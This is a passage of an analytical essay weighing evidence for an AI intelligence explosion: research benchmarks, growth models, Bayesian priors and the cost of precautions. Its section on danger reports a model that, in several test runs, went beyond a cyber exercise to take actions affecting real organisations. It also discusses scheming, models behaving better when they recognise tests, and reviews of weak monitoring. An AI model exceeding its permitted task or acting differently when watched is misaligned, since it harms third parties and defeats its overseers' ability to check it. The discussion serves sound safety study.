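Every task in TasteVal came with a score for the models to raise, but much AI research has no such measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, Claude had six days, access to chips, and $3,000 for running the model to write a paper good enough for the same conference. Those researchers then graded Claude's papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

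The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious within ten hours. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer did not accept a draft in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

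Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also discloses that Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias is unlikely to explain the grades, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

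*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas chose to do. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people worked on, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people used. As groups of agents were made up to 17 times larger, their performance levelled off well below the human level. This is a reason for caution about growth models in which more copies of an AI provide more research effort. However, the comparison favours people, since a proposal better than anything they tried would count as a miss.

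### How the results fit together

Opus 4.8 wrote the rejected papers, and the newer Opus 5.5 beat the experts. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly below the human standard. Part of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing models a few months apart.

The rest comes from what the researchers gave the models. In TasteVal, a model learns within minutes whether an experiment has helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores on four of their tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically secure, but it is in the expected direction. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no score at all, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether a result was worth having.

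Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, using the example of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One deep improvement was Muon, a training method that people developed through original mathematical research and that cut the training time by 21%. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress on their own tasks has come from shallow and moderate improvements, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and may slow down if further gains require new ideas.

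Someone who expects an explosion within three years should have expected the multiplier to climb quickly in 2026, as it did. Someone who expects none for decades can account for the climb by saying that checkable tasks always improve first, but did not predict one so steep. TasteVal is therefore weak evidence for an early explosion.

The rejected papers are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to earn at least a "weak accept", and the median answer was 30%. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that someone thought 70% likely can multiply their probability for any claim by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The agents' engineering was more surprising, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they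 could not fix. Rejections in 2028 would be stronger evidence, because an explosion due within three years should by then have produced research that experts accept.

### A speed-up inside one company

The most direct measurements of AI improving AI come from companies' own records. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. By that figure, if the models are improving twice as fast as before, they would be improving about 1.2 times as fast without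 AI's help.

The most dramatic numbers came from informal polls, in which employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

Toby Ord estimates a lower speed-up of about 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. His estimate allows for the one-off jump that usually comes with a much larger training run, since Claude Mythos's run was much larger than those of its predecessors. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

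Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check. METR's word is therefore like the police commissioner's in Yudkowsky's example, a good reason to raise one's probability for the claim but not enough to make it well confirmed.

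An intelligence explosion requires the pace of improvement to keep rising, so a company that improves its models twice as fast as before is not yet in one. Before METR's assessment, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### From a test result to a future system

A measured result supports a claim about an intelligence explosion only through several intermediate claims, each of which needs an assumption to link it to the one before. The table starts from TasteVal's main result, and each row depends on the one above it.

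| Claim | Bridging assumption | Present evidence on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 matched the best experts on seven tasks with, on average, less than half the computing | None, this is the measurement | Interval of 1.15 to 4.37 |
| AI systems choose experiments better than experts do in company research | Short tasks on one chip resemble work on thousands of chips | Hiding the scores roughly halved the multiplier |
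| AI systems can do the whole of AI research | The skills that the test leaves out are as good, or soon will be | The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers |
| Later systems will do it far better than people | The trend since December 2025 continues | Less than a year of data |
| Each improvement brings the next one sooner | Returns to research stay high and computing power does not run short | Estimates of returns fall on both sides of the threshold |
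| The process ends far above human ability | Nothing stops it on the way | None from present systems |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about pathways to extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. The gap between the second and third rows is especially wide. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks, and TasteVal covers only a few of them.

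Jaffe and Sherburn show how much these assumptions matter by putting their result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The model estimates the chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit. With project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance is 51%. With TasteVal's faster rate, it is 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations because they depend on the rate holding in company research, the rate continuing, and the untested parts of taste improving equally fast. If there is a 50% chance that all three assumptions hold, and the 51% estimate applies otherwise, the overall chance is about 70%. That figure still depends on the rest of the model being right.

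They also added taste to the calculation in which Cunningham and colleagues had found that AI progress does not yet sustain itself. With AI directing every experiment and no research money going to people, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

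### What tests can show about danger

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect it to be dangerous. Tests on present systems bear on that too, though they are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Nine runs are enough to show that the model can behave this way.

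Forty-three runs without harmful behaviour would have established much less. If a model did something harmful once in a thousand runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 43 runs would be 0.999⁴³, or about 96%. A company that runs the model millions of times would still see the behaviour thousands of times. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case extra runs do not help.

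Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to rule out catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. The report concedes that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

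Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

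The reviewers could consistently accept the conclusion and reject Anthropic's argument for it, because they had a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever their aims and however weak the safeguards. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and it would be the first to fail in an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's argument, if it worked, could still hold for more capable models.

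The reviewers also doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a review rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio of a "low" rating is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That rating would raise a reader's confidence that the risk is low from 80% to only 86%.

METR has reached similar verdicts on whether AI research done by AI could lead to catastrophe. It reviewed the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's Risk Report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. It reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and wrote that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly already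 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Some dangers depend on what an AI is trying to do. Researchers say an AI is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they have run many experiments to test whether current models do this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

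A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned signs from American Sign Language, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers thought she had coined a word. She might have meant "water bird", or she might have signed first at the water and then at the bird, and one episode was not enough to tell which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings of the lessons and found that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made.

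Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same faults in research on scheming. Researchers attribute human traits to the system too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count against it. The criticism is justified wherever a published transcript shows a model "deciding" to deceive and nobody has checked how the model behaves without instructions that invite deception. Terrace's work is also encouraging, because he made progress on the question with better methods.

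One reply is that a system can be dangerous without human-like intentions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified goals can produce catastrophic behaviour without any malice, and the organisations that Mythos 5 affected had a problem whether or not the model was scheming. The institute also reported a count of runs, which is much better evidence than an anecdote. This reply works for harm that has already happened, but not for the prediction that models will behave well until they are strong enough to take control. That prediction is about aims, and the same behaviour can have several explanations. A critic's list reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents of Claude hacking strangers on a faulty test setup, not on the model's goals. The company later withdrew from that position.

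AI developers replace their models every few months, so even if careful tests found that the models of 2025 did not scheme, the tests would have to be repeated on those of 2027. In contrast, a careful negative result about apes stays true, because chimpanzees today are no better at language than Nim was.

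## How much evidence belief requires

Trends, growth models, analogies, forecasts and tests all provide some evidence about an intelligence explosion, but none is conclusive. How much they should change a reader's belief depends on the prior probability of an explosion and on how much these sources of evidence overlap.

### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad begins his case against the singularity hypothesis with the sceptical maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Muehlhauser thought such maxims too loose, but Thorstad makes this one precise. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, so it needs strong evidence before it deserves much belief.

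Thorstad finds the growth extraordinary. A quantity that grows by 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years needs twenty. Most advocates have in mind something faster, called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's did. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. On Thorstad's reading, the growth must also continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice.

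He thinks readers should give such growth a low probability until advocates offer many excellent reasons to expect it. In his view, showing that it is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, is not enough.

Thorstad's maxim follows from Bayes' theorem. If a claim has prior probability *p*, raising that probability to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

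| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 18,981 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 19 million |

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky accept the theorem, so they must also accept the maxim. They can dispute only the prior, which Thorstad calls low without giving a number.

A claim that would be remarkable if true is not necessarily improbable beforehand. A total eclipse is spectacular, but astronomers can predict the next one with near certainty. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49, any particular combination is unremarkable but has a probability of about 1 in 14 million. Yet one line in a newspaper is enough to make us believe it came up, because a newspaper that misprints the result will almost never misprint it as that combination. A forecast of the singularity is much weaker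 evidence, because people have often made such forecasts when no singularity was coming.

Making a singularity claim more specific lowers its prior, but the prior isn't low merely because a singularity would be astonishing. Bostrom's 18-month curve is one version among many, so a tiny prior for it doesn't imply a tiny prior for the singularity hypothesis as a whole. That hypothesis could be true if AI made research ten times as fast, even if growth never came near infinity. Thorstad's objection is strongest against the hyperbolic versions and weakest against transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends the weaker claim in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), arguing that transformative AI within a few decades "is not as extraordinary a claim as one might think". Since AI can be transformative without an explosion, an advocate of the explosion needs a further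 argument.

Recent events might also raise the prior. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in a decade when AI progress has already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. This is a sensible way to choose between decades, but anyone who raises the prior because of recent progress cannot then cite that progress as evidence too. Climate modellers have to avoid the same kind of double-counting.

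### Whether economic history makes the claim ordinary

Some of Thorstad's readers reply that hyperbolic growth is nothing unusual, because the world economy has grown that way for most of history. The most careful version of this case comes from David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a growth model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, the model is:

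growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. Most of the historical output figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions for them. When he ran the model forward from 2019, an explosion was almost certain, and the median year was 2047.

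If the economy has always behaved this way, steady growth of 2.5% a year or less, which Roodman treats as the conventional view, is the forecast that needs defending. He adds that economists get steady growth from their standard models by assuming it. When every input in a model, including population and technology, depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. His equation leaves out, for example, the limited flow of energy from the sun. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, which could mean a collapse as well as a boom.

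The main difficulty in extending the curve is the data since 1960, which fall lower and lower in the range that Roodman's model predicts. On a curve of this kind, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left, so a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. The predicted date has also moved later, from a median of 2031 when Roodman used data only up to 2000 to 2047 when he used data up to 2019.

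Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers a good explanation for the slowdown. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. He thinks growth theory can explain both facts once it accounts for the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. Smaller families broke the feedback loop between population and technology that had driven growth. AI workers could restart it, but the forecast would then depend on such AI arriving, and ancient growth figures provide no evidence about when it will.

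The ancient figures are also poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, the economist Michael Kremer's widely used estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. One commenter, who still favoured the acceleration, agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 would distort the comparison between growth before and after that year.

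Errors in the early data affect Roodman's projected date less than they affect his account of the past. When he shifted the figures up and then down, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the oldest, the median year moved only to 2043 or 2050. A comment on Garfinkel's post adds that growth does not have to rise in full proportion to output, as Kremer assumed it did, because any *B* above zero still leads to infinity. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, also accepts the acceleration, though without much confidence, and calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

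The commenters on Garfinkel's post also disagreed about priors. One preferred a continuous acceleration because it has fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate growth rates, each with its own starting date. Another gave this little weight and relied on concrete accounts of what caused each historical shift, which made sudden changes seem more likely to him. So using the growth record to settle the prior for an intelligence explosion requires another prior, about how economies grow.

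History makes some priors hard to defend. Growth has sped up enormously at least once and probably twice, so one in a million is too low for the claim that it will do so again. But Roodman's series measures output, not machine intelligence, and the acceleration stopped two generations ago, so the series doesn't support a prior near 50% for an intelligence explosion. Reasonable priors can still differ widely. If one informed reader starts at 1% and another at 20%, evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10 takes the first to 9% and the second to 71%. A claim is not well confirmed when reasonable readers can remain that far apart after seeing the same evidence.

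### Adding up the evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong. Someone who starts with a probability of 1% and finds three independent lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 5 × 5 × 5 and gets 125 to 99, or about 56%. But if all three lines repeat one underlying fact, as when two newspapers copy a third, only one factor of 5 counts. The odds are then 5 to 99, or about 5%.

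Most real cases fall between these two. The correct rule is to ask how much more likely each new line of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the lines already counted. If the first line has a ratio of 5, the second 2 and the third 1.5, the odds become 15 to 99, a probability of about 13%.

The kinds of evidence for an intelligence explosion overlap a good deal.

| Kind of evidence | What it largely depends on | Where the same material appears again |
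|---|---|---|
| Trends in AI ability | METR's time horizons and benchmark scores | Growth models, forecasts, scenarios |
| Growth models of self-improvement | Records of software progress, and METR's horizons for Tadepalli's capability estimate | Trends |
| Expert forecasts | The same trends, and remarks by a few company heads | Trends, companies' statements |
| Tests on present systems | The newest models of a few companies | Trends, companies' own records |
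| Long-run growth | Reconstructed population figures | Von Foerster's curve, Kremer's and Roodman's models |

METR's time horizons appear most often. The AI Futures Project used them for its 2027 scenario, Tadepalli derived his return to capability from them, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict them. METR's trend, Tadepalli's model, the 2027 scenario and the panel's forecasts rely on some of the same measurements, so they are not four independent reasons to expect an explosion. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were badly wrong, all four would be weaker.

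The historical evidence overlaps even more. Roodman calculates early output by multiplying population by income per person. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, his population figure rises 42-fold and his income figure by only 17%, so his output curve for that period is almost entirely a population curve and adds little to von Foerster's. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth rises with the size of the economy, but it uses a series by the economist Brad DeLong that Roodman used to check his own. The agreement between the two series is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both men were reconstructing a past that left few records.

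Some lines of evidence are more independent. Economists measured the returns to research in computer chess from the records of chess programs, which don't depend on METR's tasks. The evolution of the human brain is independent of both, though it supports little beyond the possibility of general intelligence. METR's assessment of Anthropic uses records that other forecasters have not seen, but it concerns the same family of models that scored well in TasteVal.

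Sceptics can also double-count evidence. The fall in population growth after the 1960s and the failure of world output to accelerate are largely one event, so together they count against the hyperbolic curve only a little more than either would alone.

### Chains of premises

Combining evidence for one claim is only part of the work, because the singularity hypothesis contains several claims. In the blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), Michael Nielsen divided it into three steps that he took from Vinge. In step A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In step B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. In step C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A:

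p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

The term p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen, a physicist, asked which values a reasonable person could hold for each term, rather than arguing for a particular value. He ruled out extreme values because people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought that giving A a probability of 1% would require a deep understanding of human thought that nobody had.

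| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level machines within a century | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | about 1% to 51% |

Nielsen's limits are judgements, but his method shows where people disagree. The progress of the past few years is mainly evidence about A. Even if we now set p(A) to 1, his widest range would still run from 2% to 81%. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about whether machines would keep improving themselves and what would follow, and benchmark successes are much weaker evidence on those questions.

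A reader objected that the method assigns a respectable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen answered by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit around Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, engineers control their weight closely, and a teapot on board would have affected the steering. We can give the teapot a tiny probability because we know a lot about how it would have to get there. A sceptic who wants to give the singularity a tiny probability needs reasons of the same kind.

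Another reader pointed out that the result depends on how many steps one chooses. Suppose someone inserts a step between B and C, such as that the new machines care about the physical world, and gives each half a range of 0.2 to 0.9. The estimate of p(C|B) then falls from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81. Nielsen replied that splitting a step cannot change its probability. That is mathematically correct, but the reader is right that people who apply the same cautious range to every step will make any claim look improbable by describing it in more detail. One can catch this error by also estimating the whole directly and finding out why the two estimates differ.

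The participant who asked Yudkowsky in 2010 about his long chain of reasoning complained that he had not written it down formally, but also suggested in his defence that it might be a web, which holds when one strand breaks, rather than a chain. Many advocates argue similarly that an outcome reachable by many routes is more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. AI might improve its own software, design better chips, earn the money for more computers or run copies of human minds. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Showing that one scenario is implausible therefore only slightly weakens the hypothesis.

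The calculation fails if the routes share a premise. Suppose that every route requires returns to research to stay high, that this has a probability of 20%, and that each of the five then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Adding more such routes can never raise it above 20%. An advocate who counts routes to an explosion also has to count the many ways for one not to happen.

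Both sides can check such sums only if someone writes the premises down. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked the Singularity Institute to write down the argument for what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AI without a design known to be safe would very probably end humanity. He could not find the argument set out in one place, so he reconstructed it as a short series of numbered claims and said which he rejected. On Less Wrong, a defender of the idea soon answered that Goertzel had confused humans with AIs in his reply to the second claim, and that some version of the fourth followed from the first two. Because the claims were numbered, the two sides could find where they disagreed.

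In the same discussion, Kruel asked for the institute's main propositions, its variables and references to research by outsiders. One commenter suspected that Kruel would think of new demands if the institute met these. That is a fair worry, and a critic can remove it by saying in advance what would satisfy him.

### What a credible argument owes its reader

Anyone who wants strangers to believe in an intelligence explosion should give them six things:

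1. A defined claim. Readers need to know whether the author is predicting transformative AI, a tenfold speed-up in research or a curve like Bostrom's, since these have different priors.
2. The premises in writing, with the bridging assumptions marked as such.
3. A probability for each premise, given the ones before it, and a separate estimate for the conclusion.
4. Predictions with dates, about things that should happen on the way.
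5. Some results that would change the author's mind, and by how much.
6. The same standard for the opposite claim.

Few works supply all six. Muehlhauser's book gives a rough date and a firm conclusion but no probabilities for the steps. Nielsen gives a definition, premises and probabilities but no intermediate predictions. AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for critics to score it within months, which is to its credit whatever the score.

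Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His arguments about scarce ideas and bottlenecks are reasons to lower its probability, but they do not show that returns to AI research are below the level an intelligence explosion requires. Most published estimates allow for returns above or below that level. He also published in 2024, before the tests of whether AI systems can choose experiments. A critic who still gives the hypothesis 1% should give a reason to think that the test results were about as likely without an explosion on the way as with one.

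*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, three of which resemble the list above: researchers should match the strength of each claim to measured support, keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know, and clearly label conjecture. Navaie also wants them to register hypotheses before they see the results, which serves the same purpose as dating a prediction. For major safety claims, the code would require an independent team to try to break the result.

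In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon. Researchers who argue for an explosion from their own models also mostly lack them. The most useful outside checks so far, such as the recalculations of METR's trend, happened because METR had published its data.

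Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way to handle secret evidence. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to make authors list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, with its scope and the material a reader would need to check it. Authors would publish that material where they safely could. Otherwise they would show it to confidential reviewers, and the claim would count as strong but qualified. If confidential review were also impossible, the claim could remain in the paper as background, but the authors could not use it to justify releasing a model.

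By analogy, METR's assessment of Anthropic belongs in the middle group, since outsiders could not fully check it. Much of the older case for the singularity does not need such an arrangement, because its premises were never secret and its proponents could have listed them at any time.

Both proposals put the heavier burden of proof on whoever says that a system is safe, and Navaie wants the required evidence to grow with the harm that the claim rules out. These requirements concern when to rely on a claim and do not make it less probable, so believers and sceptics can still be held to the same standard when they predict what will happen.

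## How much evidence action requires

People often have to decide what to do about a claim long before anyone has confirmed it. An advocate who admits that an intelligence explosion is not well confirmed can still ask governments and companies to prepare for one. How much evidence they need to justify preparing depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### Comparing costs

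Suppose a flood would do $1,000 million of damage to a town. The council can buy pumps for $1 million, which would prevent half the damage, or build a wall for $300 million, which would prevent all of it. The expected cost of each choice is the price of the precaution plus the probability of a flood times the damage it would still do. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Cost if no flood | Cost if flood | Expected cost at 0.01% | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 70% |
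|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 700 |
| Buy pumps | 1 | 501 | 1.05 | 6 | 351 |
| Build a wall | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If the probability is 1%, the council should buy the pumps, even though it is 99% confident that there will be no flood. A precaution becomes better than doing nothing at this point:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

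For the pumps this is 1/500, or 0.2%. The wall beats doing nothing only above 30%, and beats the pumps only above about 60%. The standard of proof for action can therefore range from a small probability for a cheap measure to something close to belief for a very expensive one.

The council still needs grounds for its probability estimate. The pumps waste money if the probability is 0.01% and save it if the probability is 1%, so a pump salesman could settle the question by making up a figure of 1%. But the council doesn't need an exact figure if every probability the evidence allows is on the same side of 0.2%. Nielsen's widest range for the singularity was 0.2% to 73%, and a precaution as cheap and effective as the pumps would be worth taking over almost all of that range.

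Few precautions against an intelligence explosion are likely to prevent a catastrophe, because an explosion might do no harm and a precaution might fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an explosion, a 10% chance that an explosion would cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the precaution would prevent it. The precaution then has a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it is worth taking only if it costs less than a thousandth of the damage the catastrophe would cause. The same money might also do more good on a problem that people understand better, so the precaution should be compared with other uses of the money as well as with doing nothing.

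### Pascal's mugging

The break-even probability shrinks as the possible loss grows, so an advocate who names a large enough loss seems able to justify anything. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, summarises Nick Bostrom's story about this problem, in which a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal gives the promise a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ and the mugger offers 10¹⁷ coins, the expected value is 100 coins, which may be more than the wallet holds. In Balfour's sequel, a new mugger robs Pascal's descendant by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

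One reply is that the probabilities in AI safety are nowhere near that small. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests one in a million as the lower limit for ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Ignoring small risks can also be a bad policy in the long run. By the post's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being seriously injured.

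Others change the probability instead. According to *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the same forum, one could hold that the chance of anyone having power over 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ. The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer, because each larger promise is proportionally less believable. But *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* describes a listener who takes this too far and gives a stranger's claim a probability of 1 in a googolplex (10^(10¹⁰⁰)). Hardly any evidence could change his mind. Even if he started from the far higher probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10²⁴ would raise it only to 1 in 10⁷⁶.

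A commenter on the first post offers a better test, which is whether the probability has any support. Astronomers could act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping an asteroid if they had worked it out from good observations. A made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so multiplying it by a very large stake means little. By this test, the case for preparing for an intelligence explosion is not a Pascal's mugging, since trends and growth models give it some support. But they support probabilities of roughly 1% or more, so an advocate who falls back on "even if it is only one in a billion" is no longer relying on that evidence.

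### The evidence dilemma

Governments cannot fill in a table like the town council's for AI with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

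Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by having it compute for longer when it answers, so training compute may no longer be a good guide to what the model can do.

The early internet is an example of waiting too long to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers were writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet became commercial, it was largely too late to build security into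 its foundations.

An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma worse, because the best evidence might arrive only shortly before the event. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so a government that waited until the acceleration was obvious could still be drafting its law when the explosion ended.

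### When the demand for proof delays action

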